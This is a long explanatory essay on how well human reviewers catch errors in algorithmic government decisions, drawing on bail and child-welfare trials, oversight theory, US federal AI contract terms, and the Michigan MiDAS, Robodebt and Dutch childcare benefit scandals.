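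Because defendants are assigned at random, each group contains about the same share of people who would offend if released. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Judges without the score release 750, of whom 150 commit a new crime and 600 don't. Judges with the score also release 750, but 140 offend and 610 don't. The judges with the score make 20 fewer mistakes, because they release ten fewer people who go on to offend and require bail from ten fewer people who would not have offended. We can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of mistakes in either group.

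The trial found that seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the accuracy of judges' decisions. Judges departed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they had not seen it and in 24.5% when they had, so seeing it made them slightly more likely to agree with it. The researchers also found no sign that seeing the recommendations made judges better at choosing which ones to reject. These results come from interim data, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final analysis. An earlier paper on preliminary data from the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on the judges' decisions.

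The trial gives Green only partial support. Seeing the score did not help the judges, but the researchers estimate that following it alone would have led to worse decisions, with bail imposed on many more people who didn't need it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also led to worse results. The judges' overrides must therefore have contained some useful judgement.

Utah's judges treated the same score very differently. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial there with 9,855 first arrests, in which judges decided from written files without a hearing. The system recommended release without bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges set cash bail in 80% of those cases when they had not seen the recommendation and in 72% when they had. Utah judges who disagreed with the system were usually harsher than it was, while those in Dane County were usually more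 lenient. The comparison isn't exact because each place uses its own formula to turn scores into recommendations, but an override rate evidently reflects local habits about bail as well as the quality of the tool.

Raw figures on later arrests can't show whether the Utah overrides were correct. Among defendants whose judges had not seen the score, 9.8% of those released in line with the recommendation faced a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 14% of those who received bail against a recommendation of release. The judges may have picked out riskier people. But some of the second group spent time in jail, where they couldn't be arrested for anything new, and bail may have changed the behaviour of others.

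In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature on criminal courts and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### A correct prediction and a wrong decision

Imai and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty about what counts as an error. The bail score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but a judge needs to know whether bail would change that.

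In a hypothetical case, two defendants each have a 30% chance of being arrested again if released without bail. Setting bail would lower the first man's chance to 10% but raise the second man's to 40%, perhaps because he would lose his job after two weeks in jail. The same risk score is accurate for both, so a judge who follows it will treat them the same way. If she releases the second man despite a recommendation to set bail, a simple audit will record that she rejected an accurate prediction, even though she made the better decision.

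The same problem arises at Allegheny County's hotline, where the score covers only one of the things a worker has to consider. For example, a family with a high score may already be under investigation. An agency that wants to measure its reviewers' performance therefore has to decide whether to assess the prediction or the decision.

### What an override rate can show

The four field studies involve very different rates of disagreement, and none of the rates is a catch rate.

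| Setting | What officials saw | Share they rejected | Evidence on whether they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | A profile of an unemployed person | 0.58% | No direct test, but the program had serious flaws |
| Allegheny County hotline | A "mandatory" investigation label | 34% | They rejected 43% of wrong labels and fewer than 34% of right ones |
| Dane County courts | A recommendation on bail | 24.5% | Seeing it made decisions no more accurate, but the score alone did worse |
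| Utah courts | A recommendation on bail | 52% | Later arrests can't settle it |

Two offices can report the same override rate even if one catches every error and the other catches none. Suppose each receives 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and overrides 5% of them. If the first office overrides exactly the 500 wrong recommendations, no errors remain. If the second overrides 500 correct ones, it adds 500 errors to the original 500 and ends up with 1,000.

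The override rate is still useful as a warning. If staff override one case in 172 and the interviews last five minutes, someone should check whether they are reading the case material. But the rate is a poor target. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. If a manager responded by asking for more disagreement, staff could easily comply by rejecting good recommendations as well as bad ones.

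An agency could measure both rates by mixing old cases, some altered as described earlier, into its caseworkers' normal work. It would then count how many wrong recommendations the caseworkers fix and how many correct ones they mistakenly change.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations to pay or refuse claims, and 500 are wrong. Reviewers overturn 40% of the wrong ones, which corrects 200 and leaves 300. They also overturn 3% of the 9,500 right ones, which creates 285 new errors and brings the total to 585, or 85 more than without review.

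Reviewers who reject even 3% of good advice do damage, because there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one. Rejecting 1% of the right recommendations therefore does as much harm as catching 19% of the wrong ones does good.

In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × false override rate

If an AI system gets 5% of its recommendations wrong and reviewers catch 40% of those errors, they catch errors in 2% of all recommendations. For review to help, they would have to wrongly override fewer than about 2.1% of the correct recommendations. If they overrode 3%, they would have to catch more than 57% of the wrong ones.

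The same formula has an awkward consequence for agencies that improve their tools. Keep the reviewers exactly as they are, with a 40% catch rate and a 3% false override rate:

| Tool's error rate | Errors without review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 870 |
| 5% | 500 | 585 |
| 2% | 200 | 414 |

The same reviewers who reduce errors when they check the least accurate of these tools double the errors of the most accurate. Review starts to add errors when the tool's own error rate falls below about 7%. An agency that tested its review process when it bought a tool, and found that it worked, could therefore be adding errors with the same process after installing a more accurate version.

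This may help explain the survey of more than 100 studies mentioned at the start, in which people paired with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. If the AI is better, people can improve on it only by choosing well when to override it.

The formula works best for questions with one right answer, such as whether a payment counts as wages. It fits the Allegheny figures less well because it treats every rejection of a right label as a mistake. Workers there rejected 43% of wrong labels and 34% of all labels, so by the formula, review would have helped only if wrong labels were very common. But a worker could have good reasons not to investigate a family with a correctly calculated score, so many of the rejections of right labels were probably sound decisions.

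### When one kind of error costs more

Counting errors gives them all equal weight. Suppose all 10,000 recommendations are to refuse a claim, a wrongful refusal costs the claimant $3,000, and paying someone who doesn't qualify costs the agency $1,000. The reviewers prevent $600,000 of harm by correcting 200 wrongful refusals, but their 285 false overrides cost the agency $285,000. Review therefore has a net benefit of $315,000, even though it adds 85 errors.

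If each review takes five minutes, the reviews take 833 hours in total and the benefit is about $378 an hour, which would comfortably cover the caseworkers' pay. Leaving aside the caseworkers' time, review prevents more harm than it causes only if a wrongful refusal does at least 1.43 times as much harm as a wrongful payment.

Review can also cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose the tool recommends withholding documents because they contain somebody's medical details, and that the tool and the reviewers have the same error rates as before. Wrongly withholding a document makes the person who asked for it wait longer, while wrongly overriding the tool lets a stranger read about a patient's illness. If each delay costs $1,000 and each disclosure $3,000, review prevents $200,000 of harm and causes $855,000. The agency would do better to let reviewers withhold more than the tool suggests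 and require a second opinion before they release anything it flagged.

These costs are hard to agree on because they usually fall on different people. The claimant bears the cost of a wrongful refusal, and taxpayers bear the cost of a wrongful payment. An agency under pressure to cut spending may give too much weight to wrongful payments. It should set a figure for each cost before it measures its reviewers, because afterwards it could choose figures that justify what it was already doing.

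Reviewers may also reject some kinds of error more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but in violent crime cases they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly low.

### How reliance changes over time

Testing reviewers in their first month may not predict how well they catch errors in their twelfth. In research that Spatola summarises, people who received direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more over time than people whose system supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, the more reliant people were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola gives no figures for how far a catch rate might fall.

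If reviewers' catch rate falls, review could start to add more errors than it removes. Suppose reviewers start with a 60% catch rate and a 2% false override rate, which reduces the tool's 500 errors to 390. A year later, the catch rate has dropped to 30%, and the same tool and staff produce 540 errors. Review began to do more harm than good when the catch rate fell below 38%. The agency would have no reason to notice, because the tool would be as accurate as before and the caseworkers would probably be working faster.

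The effect is particularly worrying for chatbots, which usually answer directly in fluent prose. It also casts some doubt on how long the Allegheny result would last, because those workers had screened calls without a score until they got the tool. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. Visible errors seem to keep people alert, but a tool that is nearly always right makes very few.

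### Changes that improve detection

The most promising change is to have the official record a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation. Green cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, and by Green and Chen, in which this kind of prompt improved the decisions people made with algorithms. The Allegheny result is consistent with this, since workers there had heard the call and so had something to compare with the score. In Ruth Dale's claim, the caseworker would have to decide what the April payment was before seeing that the tool had classified it as wages.

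The main drawback of having a reviewer judge each claim before she sees the AI's recommendation is the time she needs to read the file. If this takes 12 minutes per claim, and checking a recommendation against a summary takes three, the agency would need 2,000 hours instead of 500 to review 10,000 claims. If judging first raised the catch rate from 40% to 70% and left false overrides at 3%, the number of errors would fall from 585 to 435. The extra 1,500 hours would prevent 150 errors, at ten hours each. With no review, however, there would be 500 errors, so the full 2,000 hours would prevent only 65, at about 31 hours each.

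With the same figures, the agency would gain more by reducing false overrides. If the catch rate stayed at 40% but false overrides fell from 3% to 1%, 395 errors would remain. Officials have little reason to overturn a conclusion they have already reached themselves, so judging first might also reduce false overrides, though the size of any effect would need testing.

Many agencies already try to control overrides by requiring a written reason or a supervisor's approval. Green lists both among the measures that researchers should evaluate. Polish counsellors had to write a justification and changed 0.58% of profiles. Hotline workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label and still rejected a third of them. These requirements can't fully explain the difference, because the Polish counsellors had a few minutes for each person and feared being blamed,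 while the hotline workers could consult the original records. Making overrides harder will probably prevent some good ones along with the bad, and it may prevent nearly all overrides where staff are already rushed.

Explanations do not reliably help people catch an AI system's errors. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong, and a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its errors. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations useful only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to look closely. A link to the right payslip might meet these conditions, but three paragraphs on how the tool weighs different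 kinds of income probably wouldn't.

Training has some effect, but automation bias persists even when people have been trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that people follow machines less blindly when they expect to answer to others for their decisions. In the Polish case, counsellors answered to their supervisors and still deferred almost completely, but they had to justify themselves only when they disagreed with the program. An agency could also ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements, so that reviewers might have to explain a decision whether or not they agreed with the system. If each explanation took four minutes, sampling 5% of 10,000 decisions would add about 33 hours of work.

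## What does a reviewer need, and who answers when review fails?

A caseworker who has to give reasons for agreeing with a tool also needs the means to disagree with it. Ruth Dale's caseworker could be careful and sceptical and still refuse the claim, because nobody scanned the payslip or because 39 other files are waiting. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list four things a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively. On their account, someone who lacks any of the first three isn't morally responsible for the result.

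### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can do that reliably if she has:

- **Causal power.** She can really change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this test, and so does an office that ignores her corrections.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.
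- **Self-control.** She can choose any action open to her and carry it out. Someone badly short of sleep may lack this, as may anyone whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. A racist who oversaw university admissions could have the other three and use them to mark down applicants of colour.

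She needs all four, so more of one can't make up for the lack of another. Suppose Dale's agency gives its caseworkers full authority, but the decisive document is missing from 20% of files, caseworkers are too rushed to read 30% of files properly, and in 10% of cases they are reluctant to overrule the tool. If these problems occur independently, all four conditions hold in 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 of cases, or about 50%. Removing the reluctance alone would raise this to 56%, scanning every document alone would raise it to 63%, and allowing enough time alone would raise it to 72%. An agency that responds to missed errors with a course on scepticism may therefore be addressing the smallest of its problems.

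Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough in a given job. Their paper is conceptual, and they say some of the links they draw between working conditions and effectiveness still need empirical research. An agency therefore has to set its own thresholds and test them.

### What an agency can check

The conditions become more useful when an agency turns them into tests that an auditor could repeat.

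| What the reviewer needs | Condition it mainly serves | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Causal power | Have her change the result on a test claim, and see whether the payment follows |
| Source documents | Epistemic access | Ask her to find the payslip behind an entry for "wages" |
| Time per case | Causal power and epistemic access | Time some full readings and compare them with the daily quota |
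| Training | All four | Give her claims with known errors and count how many she finds |
| Attention | Self-control | Compare the planted errors she finds in her first and last hours |
| Freedom from penalty | Fitting intentions | See whether staff who make sound overrides get worse appraisals |
| Recorded reasons | Epistemic access and fitting intentions | Read her reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing |

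New York's repealed definition of human review covered authority and training, which are among the easiest requirements to check. Time is almost as easy to verify. If reading a file takes 12 minutes and a caseworker spends seven hours a day on reviews, she can handle 35 claims. A quota of 40 leaves her ten and a half minutes for each, so the manager who set it has in effect decided that she will skim some files.

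Intentions are harder to inspect, though an agency can look for conflicts between a reviewer's duties. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who has to prevent unfairness in a hiring tool while inviting only the best candidates to interview. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. A caseworker whose bonus depends on clearing the backlog is in a similar position. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a job that offers autonomy and stimulating work makes people more likely to want to do it well, but accepts that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad motives.

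The EU's AI Act covers much of this, but Sterz and colleagues find little in Article 14 that directly addresses overseers' intentions. They also point out that its list of what overseers must be able to do mentions a system's output but not its input. In Dale's claim, the input needed checking, because the record of the April payment didn't show that it was holiday pay.

### When disagreeing means writing a report

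Requiring officials to record their reasons can backfire. Sterz and colleagues warn that an official who has to file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if she doubts that she could explain herself well. This may have happened at the Polish job centres.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry about Avola, software that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch municipality use to help decide whether people qualify for welfare. Avola applies legal rules that people have written into it, and doesn't learn patterns from data. In its public register of algorithms, the municipality stresses that the caseworker has the final say. One study participant, from a civil society organisation, observed that the register couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, and disagreeing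 with Avola might mean writing a report for quality assurance staff to check.

That was a possibility, but the study doesn't establish that it happened. Of its eight participants, four worked for the municipality, two for the municipal ombudsman and two for civil society organisations, and none was a caseworker. The municipality could find out quite easily by timing both choices. If a report takes 15 minutes, a caseworker who overrides the software twice a day loses half an hour, enough to read two and a half files. Unless her quota allows for that time, honest overrides count against her.

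De Troya and colleagues also warn that caseworkers may trust Avola too much because it seems simply to apply the law. Correct rules still give wrong answers if a person's records are out of date. In its own assessment of the software's effect on fundamental rights, the municipality responded to a question about error measures by saying that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". Caseworkers who hear this from their employer have little reason to look for errors.

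### The moral crumple zone

If Dale's refusal turns out to be wrong, the caseworker's name is on it. The caseworker may then become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, in a 2019 paper, called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

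Green finds this pattern in the Detroit arrest that followed a wrong facial recognition match. All three technology companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. The police chief called the investigation sloppy and said facial recognition hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers because they chose to put the system into use.

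The officers are also more to blame if they knew that 96% of matches were wrong, because they then had a strong reason to check the next one. If nobody told them, the department failed to give them the fact they most needed. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, and he doesn't want operators to escape all blame. He would reduce their blame according to whether the agency should have been using the algorithm at all, and whether it could reasonably expect people to oversee it.

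Agencies can also benefit from describing a tool in two ways, because they can then credit the algorithm for successes and blame staff for failures. Green reports that Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered criticism by calling it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review.

Sterz and colleagues offer a principled way to limit such blame. A caseworker who never received the payslip lacked epistemic access, so she wasn't responsible for refusing Dale. Taken literally, their definition excuses too much, because it depends on what the person knew. It would also excuse a caseworker who could have opened the payslip but didn't bother. It is fairer to judge a caseworker by what she could have learned in the time she had.

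Blaming powerless reviewers may not make them more careful. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. This is evidence about how people feel rather than how carefully they work, and real caseworkers may be more careful because they could lose their jobs. But a reviewer who thinks she had no control over the outcome has little reason to expect that more effort would change it.

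### Green's alternative

Green would first make the agency justify using the algorithm at all. He calls this two-stage process institutional oversight, and it would apply to high-stakes uses.

In the first, the agency writes a report. It starts by considering whether any government should allow the use, and Green says none should allow police facial recognition. If the use is acceptable in principle, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far anyone can trust the algorithm. Trust requires the agency to have tested the algorithm rigorously and opened its workings to scrutiny, with higher standards where errors do more harm.

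Applying these two factors could divide Dale's claim into parts. Deciding whether a payment counts as wages is mostly a matter of following fixed rules, so Green would let a trustworthy algorithm do most or all of that work under fairly light supervision. Deciding whether her back injury prevents her from working takes more judgement, so by default he would have a person decide and would involve the algorithm only if research shows that it helps. If the algorithm is also untrustworthy, people should decide alone.

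If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find problems, then tests with practitioners, then continued monitoring once the tool is in use.

The second stage is public approval. A city department could submit its report to the council, as departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to do for surveillance technology since 2018. State and federal agencies could publish theirs for comment, as they do with draft regulations, and respond to the comments. The federal high-impact rules already require testing and an impact assessment, but the agency itself decides whether to go ahead.

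Green's proposal adds to case review in some places and reduces it in others. He rejects simply letting algorithms run without human oversight, but he thinks too much human involvement can make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. This fits the earlier calculation, in which reviewers added errors to an accurate tool's output. His process also addresses whether the agency should be scoring disabled people at all, which a caseworker can't settle by correcting wrong refusals. He adds that better reviewers could make an unjust system harder to challenge.

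Green doesn't estimate how much staff time this would take. Suppose 40 caseworkers each spend two eight-hour days testing the tool, for 640 hours, and the report and public hearings take another 800. The total is 1,440 hours, less than the 2,000 the agency would need to review 10,000 claims at 12 minutes each. For a tool that handles 500 claims a year, 1,440 hours would cover over 14 years of case review. This is a good reason to confine the full process to high-stakes uses that affect many people and use a shorter version for rare but serious decisions. An agency would also have to repeat some of the work after a major update.

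Public review also has weaknesses. The Dutch municipality lacked the capacity to involve citizens and civil society organisations in its rights assessment, although the assessment is partly meant to start discussions with them. Elected councillors may approve a harsh tool because the people it affects are unpopular. And if a tool fails after a council has voted for it, the agency can blame the council.

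Green is less convincing when he argues that a tool that can't change decisions has no purpose. His example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. This reasoning is circular as a defence of risk scores, since a score meant to improve sentencing has to change some sentences. But a tool that finds the right page of a long file can save a caseworker ten minutes without changing her decision. An agency that wants a tool for speed should say so in its report and show that its decisions are still as good as before.

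### Review before the decision or on appeal

Appeals can correct some of the mistakes a caseworker misses, but only for people who know about the mistakes and contest them. How far appeals can replace earlier review depends largely on how many affected people contest them.

Suppose the agency refuses 10,000 claims a year, 200 of them wrongly. In one version, caseworkers review every refusal before it goes out. They overturn 40% of the wrong refusals and 3% of the correct ones, so they approve 80 claims that were wrongly refused and 294 that should have stayed refused.

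In another version, the refusals go out unreviewed. Of the 200 people the agency wrongly refused, 60 appeal, as do 240 people it rightly refused. An appeals officer, who now has each claimant's own evidence, overturns 80% of the wrong refusals appealed to her and 3% of the right ones. She corrects 48 wrong refusals and makes about seven new mistakes.

On these invented figures, the appeal route corrects fewer wrongful refusals, but it requires reviewing 300 decisions instead of 10,000 and causes far fewer wrongful payments. A fifth of the cases that reach the appeals officer are wrong, compared with one in 50 of those that reach the caseworker, and she sees fewer correct decisions that she could overturn by mistake. The appeal route doesn't help the 140 wrongly refused people who never appeal. Some won't realise that the agency made a mistake, and others will be too ill or too discouraged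 to challenge it.

More wrongly refused people might appeal if the refusal letter said, "We counted your April payment as wages. If it was holiday pay, send us the payslip." If that doubled the number who appealed, from 60 to 120, the officer would correct 96 wrong refusals, more than the caseworkers did by reviewing every refusal. The agency would have to test whether the letter has that effect. It could also send the letter two weeks before the refusal takes effect, so that Dale could supply the missing fact before her rent is due.

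The Avola study shows how weak a complaints process can be. Complaints in the Dutch municipality go to the caseworker responsible for the case, so the person who accepted a wrong recommendation may judge the complaint about it. If staff handle each complaint separately, nobody may notice that several share a cause. A claimant can go on to the ombudsman, and she or an organisation supporting her could also sue the municipality or the developer. They would need evidence of errors, but the municipality doesn't count errors, and its assessment mentions "legal tests" of the software without describing them. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, but outsiders would struggle to prove a violation if there had been one.

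### Official, agency and supplier

More than one party may have been able to prevent Dale's refusal. Sterz and colleagues allow for shared responsibility, and their conditions help divide it, but they warn against treating moral responsibility as legal liability.

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The caseworker had the payslip, the authority and enough time, and signed without looking | The caseworker |
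| The payslip never reached her, or her quota left no time to read it | The managers who set up the work |
| Nobody tested the tool on old claims with late holiday pay | The officials who approved it, and the supplier if it had promised such tests |
| The supplier knew of the fault from another customer and kept quiet | The supplier |

Whichever of these happened, the agency should answer to Dale. She didn't choose the supplier and has no contract with it, and she can't see the caseworker's quota. The agency can pay her first, then recover the money from the supplier if their contract allows it.

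The contract's terms therefore matter, and US federal terms have just changed. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, issued a clause for large language models on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). It covers GSA purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. If Dale's agency bought its tool through GSA and a language model writes the summaries, the clause would probably apply. It would not cover a purely statistical scoring program.

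According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the model must come with "commercially reasonable means" for officials to oversee it, step in and trace what it did in the work they bought it for. If a system works through intermediate steps, such as retrieving documents, it must provide a summary of the steps it records and an audit trail. These could show an investigator that the tool opened the bank record but not the payslip. The supplier doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

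The government can also suspend use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. This formally gives the agency causal power over the model, but an agency that has let its caseworkers go may have nobody to decide claims while the model is suspended.

The clause makes the main contractor responsible even for a model that another company built. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that such a contractor may depend on the model's developer to tell it about changes and security incidents. BSA, a software trade group, had objected to an earlier draft, arguing that most of the duties concerned things only the original developers control. It wanted more emphasis on disclosure and "customer responsibility". The objection has some merit, but a contractor, unlike a caseworker, can at least negotiate with the developer.

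The supplier's duties are much firmer on data than on wrong answers. It must report material violations of the clause and security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, but it must use only "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually and acknowledge uncertainty. A tool that mistakes holiday pay for wages hasn't clearly violated anything, so an agency that wants prompt warning of such faults should require it in the contract. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. This liability covers the government's costs, so compensation for wrongly refused claimants would have to come from elsewhere.

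The agency should also keep its own copy of the audit trail. Mondaq reports that the clause excludes metadata and logs from its definition of a model's data outputs, so an agency can't safely assume it owns the supplier's logs. If Dale's appeal reaches a court after the contract has ended, those logs may be the only record of which documents the tool used.

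## What can review protect when AI handles sensitive personal information?

A log showing that the tool opened Ruth Dale's bank record but not her payslip could help her win an appeal. But suppose the tool also read the notes on her depression, sent a copy to the supplier's server and inferred that she was unlikely to work again. Restoring her benefit wouldn't undo any of that. Checking outputs protects people against wrong decisions, but to protect them against misuse of their data, someone has to check earlier what goes into the system and what it keeps.

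### Wrong decisions and harmful processing

A wrong decision causes harm when it takes effect, for example when an agency stops a payment or seizes a tax refund. There is usually some time between the AI's output and that effect, during which a reviewer with the right documents can intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR mainly addresses this kind of harm.

Processing personal information with AI can harm people even if every output is correct. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, draws on a panel of 12 experts who listed ten privacy risks. AI can combine scattered details to infer something a person never disclosed. It can also identify people in supposedly anonymous records by comparing datasets. Agencies may reuse data for a new purpose, such as training a model on health records collected for treatment, and may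 find it hard to remove data from a system afterwards.

One use of AI can carry both risks. If an immigration agent using the Mobile Fortify app spots a false match and lets the person go, she prevents a wrongful arrest. But the app has already compared that person's face with a database, as FedScoop describes.

Three benefit scandals show what happens when review fails to stop wrong decisions. Two of them involved no machine learning at all.

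### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan built its fraud-detection system when it badly needed money. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and an auditor had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired private companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which issued fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

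MiDAS compared claims with wages that employers had reported for a whole quarter. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* describes MiDAS's "income-spreading" formula, which divided a quarter's income evenly among its weeks. If a man earned $1,000 a week for seven weeks, lost his job, and truthfully reported no wages while claiming benefits for the quarter's other six weeks, the formula would divide his $7,000 by 13 and assign him an income of $538 for each week. He would then appear to have lied on all six claims.

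The system then sent a questionnaire. A claimant who didn't return it, or who chose certain multiple-choice answers, received a fraud finding, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Notices and debt collection could follow automatically. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed "logic trees", and staff could have carried out any stage except generating the questionnaire.

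The state later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. In most of the reversals, the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. A figure of 93%, which the Associated Press (2017) attributed to Representative Sander Levin, came from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 cases.

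The gap between 85% and 44% could mean that investigators stopped most wrong accusations or that they stopped none. The state counted only cases that ended in a fraud finding, so the figures omit anyone an investigator cleared. The agency also didn't send cases to investigators at random. Suppose investigators received 1,000 cases and 850 of the accusations were wrong, the same share as in the computer's own findings. If they upheld all 150 sound accusations and 44% of their fraud findings were still wrong, they would have approved about 118 wrong accusations and stopped the other 732, or 86%. But if only 44% of the accusations were wrong to begin with, investigators who approved every one would have produced the same 44% error rate.

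Investigators let through almost 10,000 unsupported fraud findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons. At that point the agency had reviewed about half of the cases with staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, it had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct. To see that the finding was unsupported, she needed weekly wage records, which employers were often reluctant to supply.

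Michigan stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the settlement covered only those wrongly accused people whom the state had forced to pay, or whose tax refunds it had taken, without giving them a chance to be heard.

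The state also changed the law to require a state worker to verify every finding of unemployment fraud, according to WGVU News' *Michigan bars adjudicating fraud cases without human OK* (2017). That rule alone wouldn't have stopped an investigator from verifying a finding based on a misleading average. The bill as introduced, summarised in MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2016), was more precise. It barred penalties unless a person had examined evidence of a wilful or intentional violation, which an average can't supply. After the change, a critic told Metro Times that individuals were now applying many of the same abusive standards.

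### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency made much the same mistake with annual figures. From 2015, its scheme later known as Robodebt compared benefit records with tax office income data. If a person didn't explain a mismatch with payslips, the agency could spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment.

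Robodebt used fixed rules, not machine learning. Staff handled the first cases manually, and from 2016 an online system took over much of the work. Staff had previously tended to ask employers for payslips before claiming a debt. Robodebt shifted that task to recipients, who might have to find payslips from a job they had left five years earlier.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful. It lacked evidence for the debt because an average of her earnings couldn't prove what she had earned in a particular fortnight. Having an official calculate the average by hand would not have made it better proof.

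In 2021, the judge who approved a class action settlement said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

In July 2023, a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Under it, people would have a clear route to review, and agencies would publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The commission also wanted a body with the power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, and began consulting on the framework in November 2024.

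The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 does much less, because it doesn't require anyone to review a person's case. From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and companies that the Privacy Act covers must describe in their privacy policies automated decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests, including the kinds of personal information used. The duty also applies to software whose work is substantially and directly related to such a decision, so an agency can't avoid it just by having a caseworker sign. If Dale had made her claim in Australia, she might learn from the policy that software uses her wage data, but still be refused without anyone looking at her payslip.

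### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model trained on past cases to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International, which investigated the system in 2021, reported that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. It also found that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they did not know what to check.

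The authority interpreted the law so strictly that a parent who couldn't document a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the benefit for the entire year. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until October 2019, so even parents who appealed could lose. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, and many fell deeply into debt. The government resigned over it in January 2021 and offered wronged parents €30,000 each.

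The model was only part of the cause. Officials selected many families by investigating whole childcare agencies, without using a risk score, and the repayment rule turned a missing receipt into a ruinous debt.

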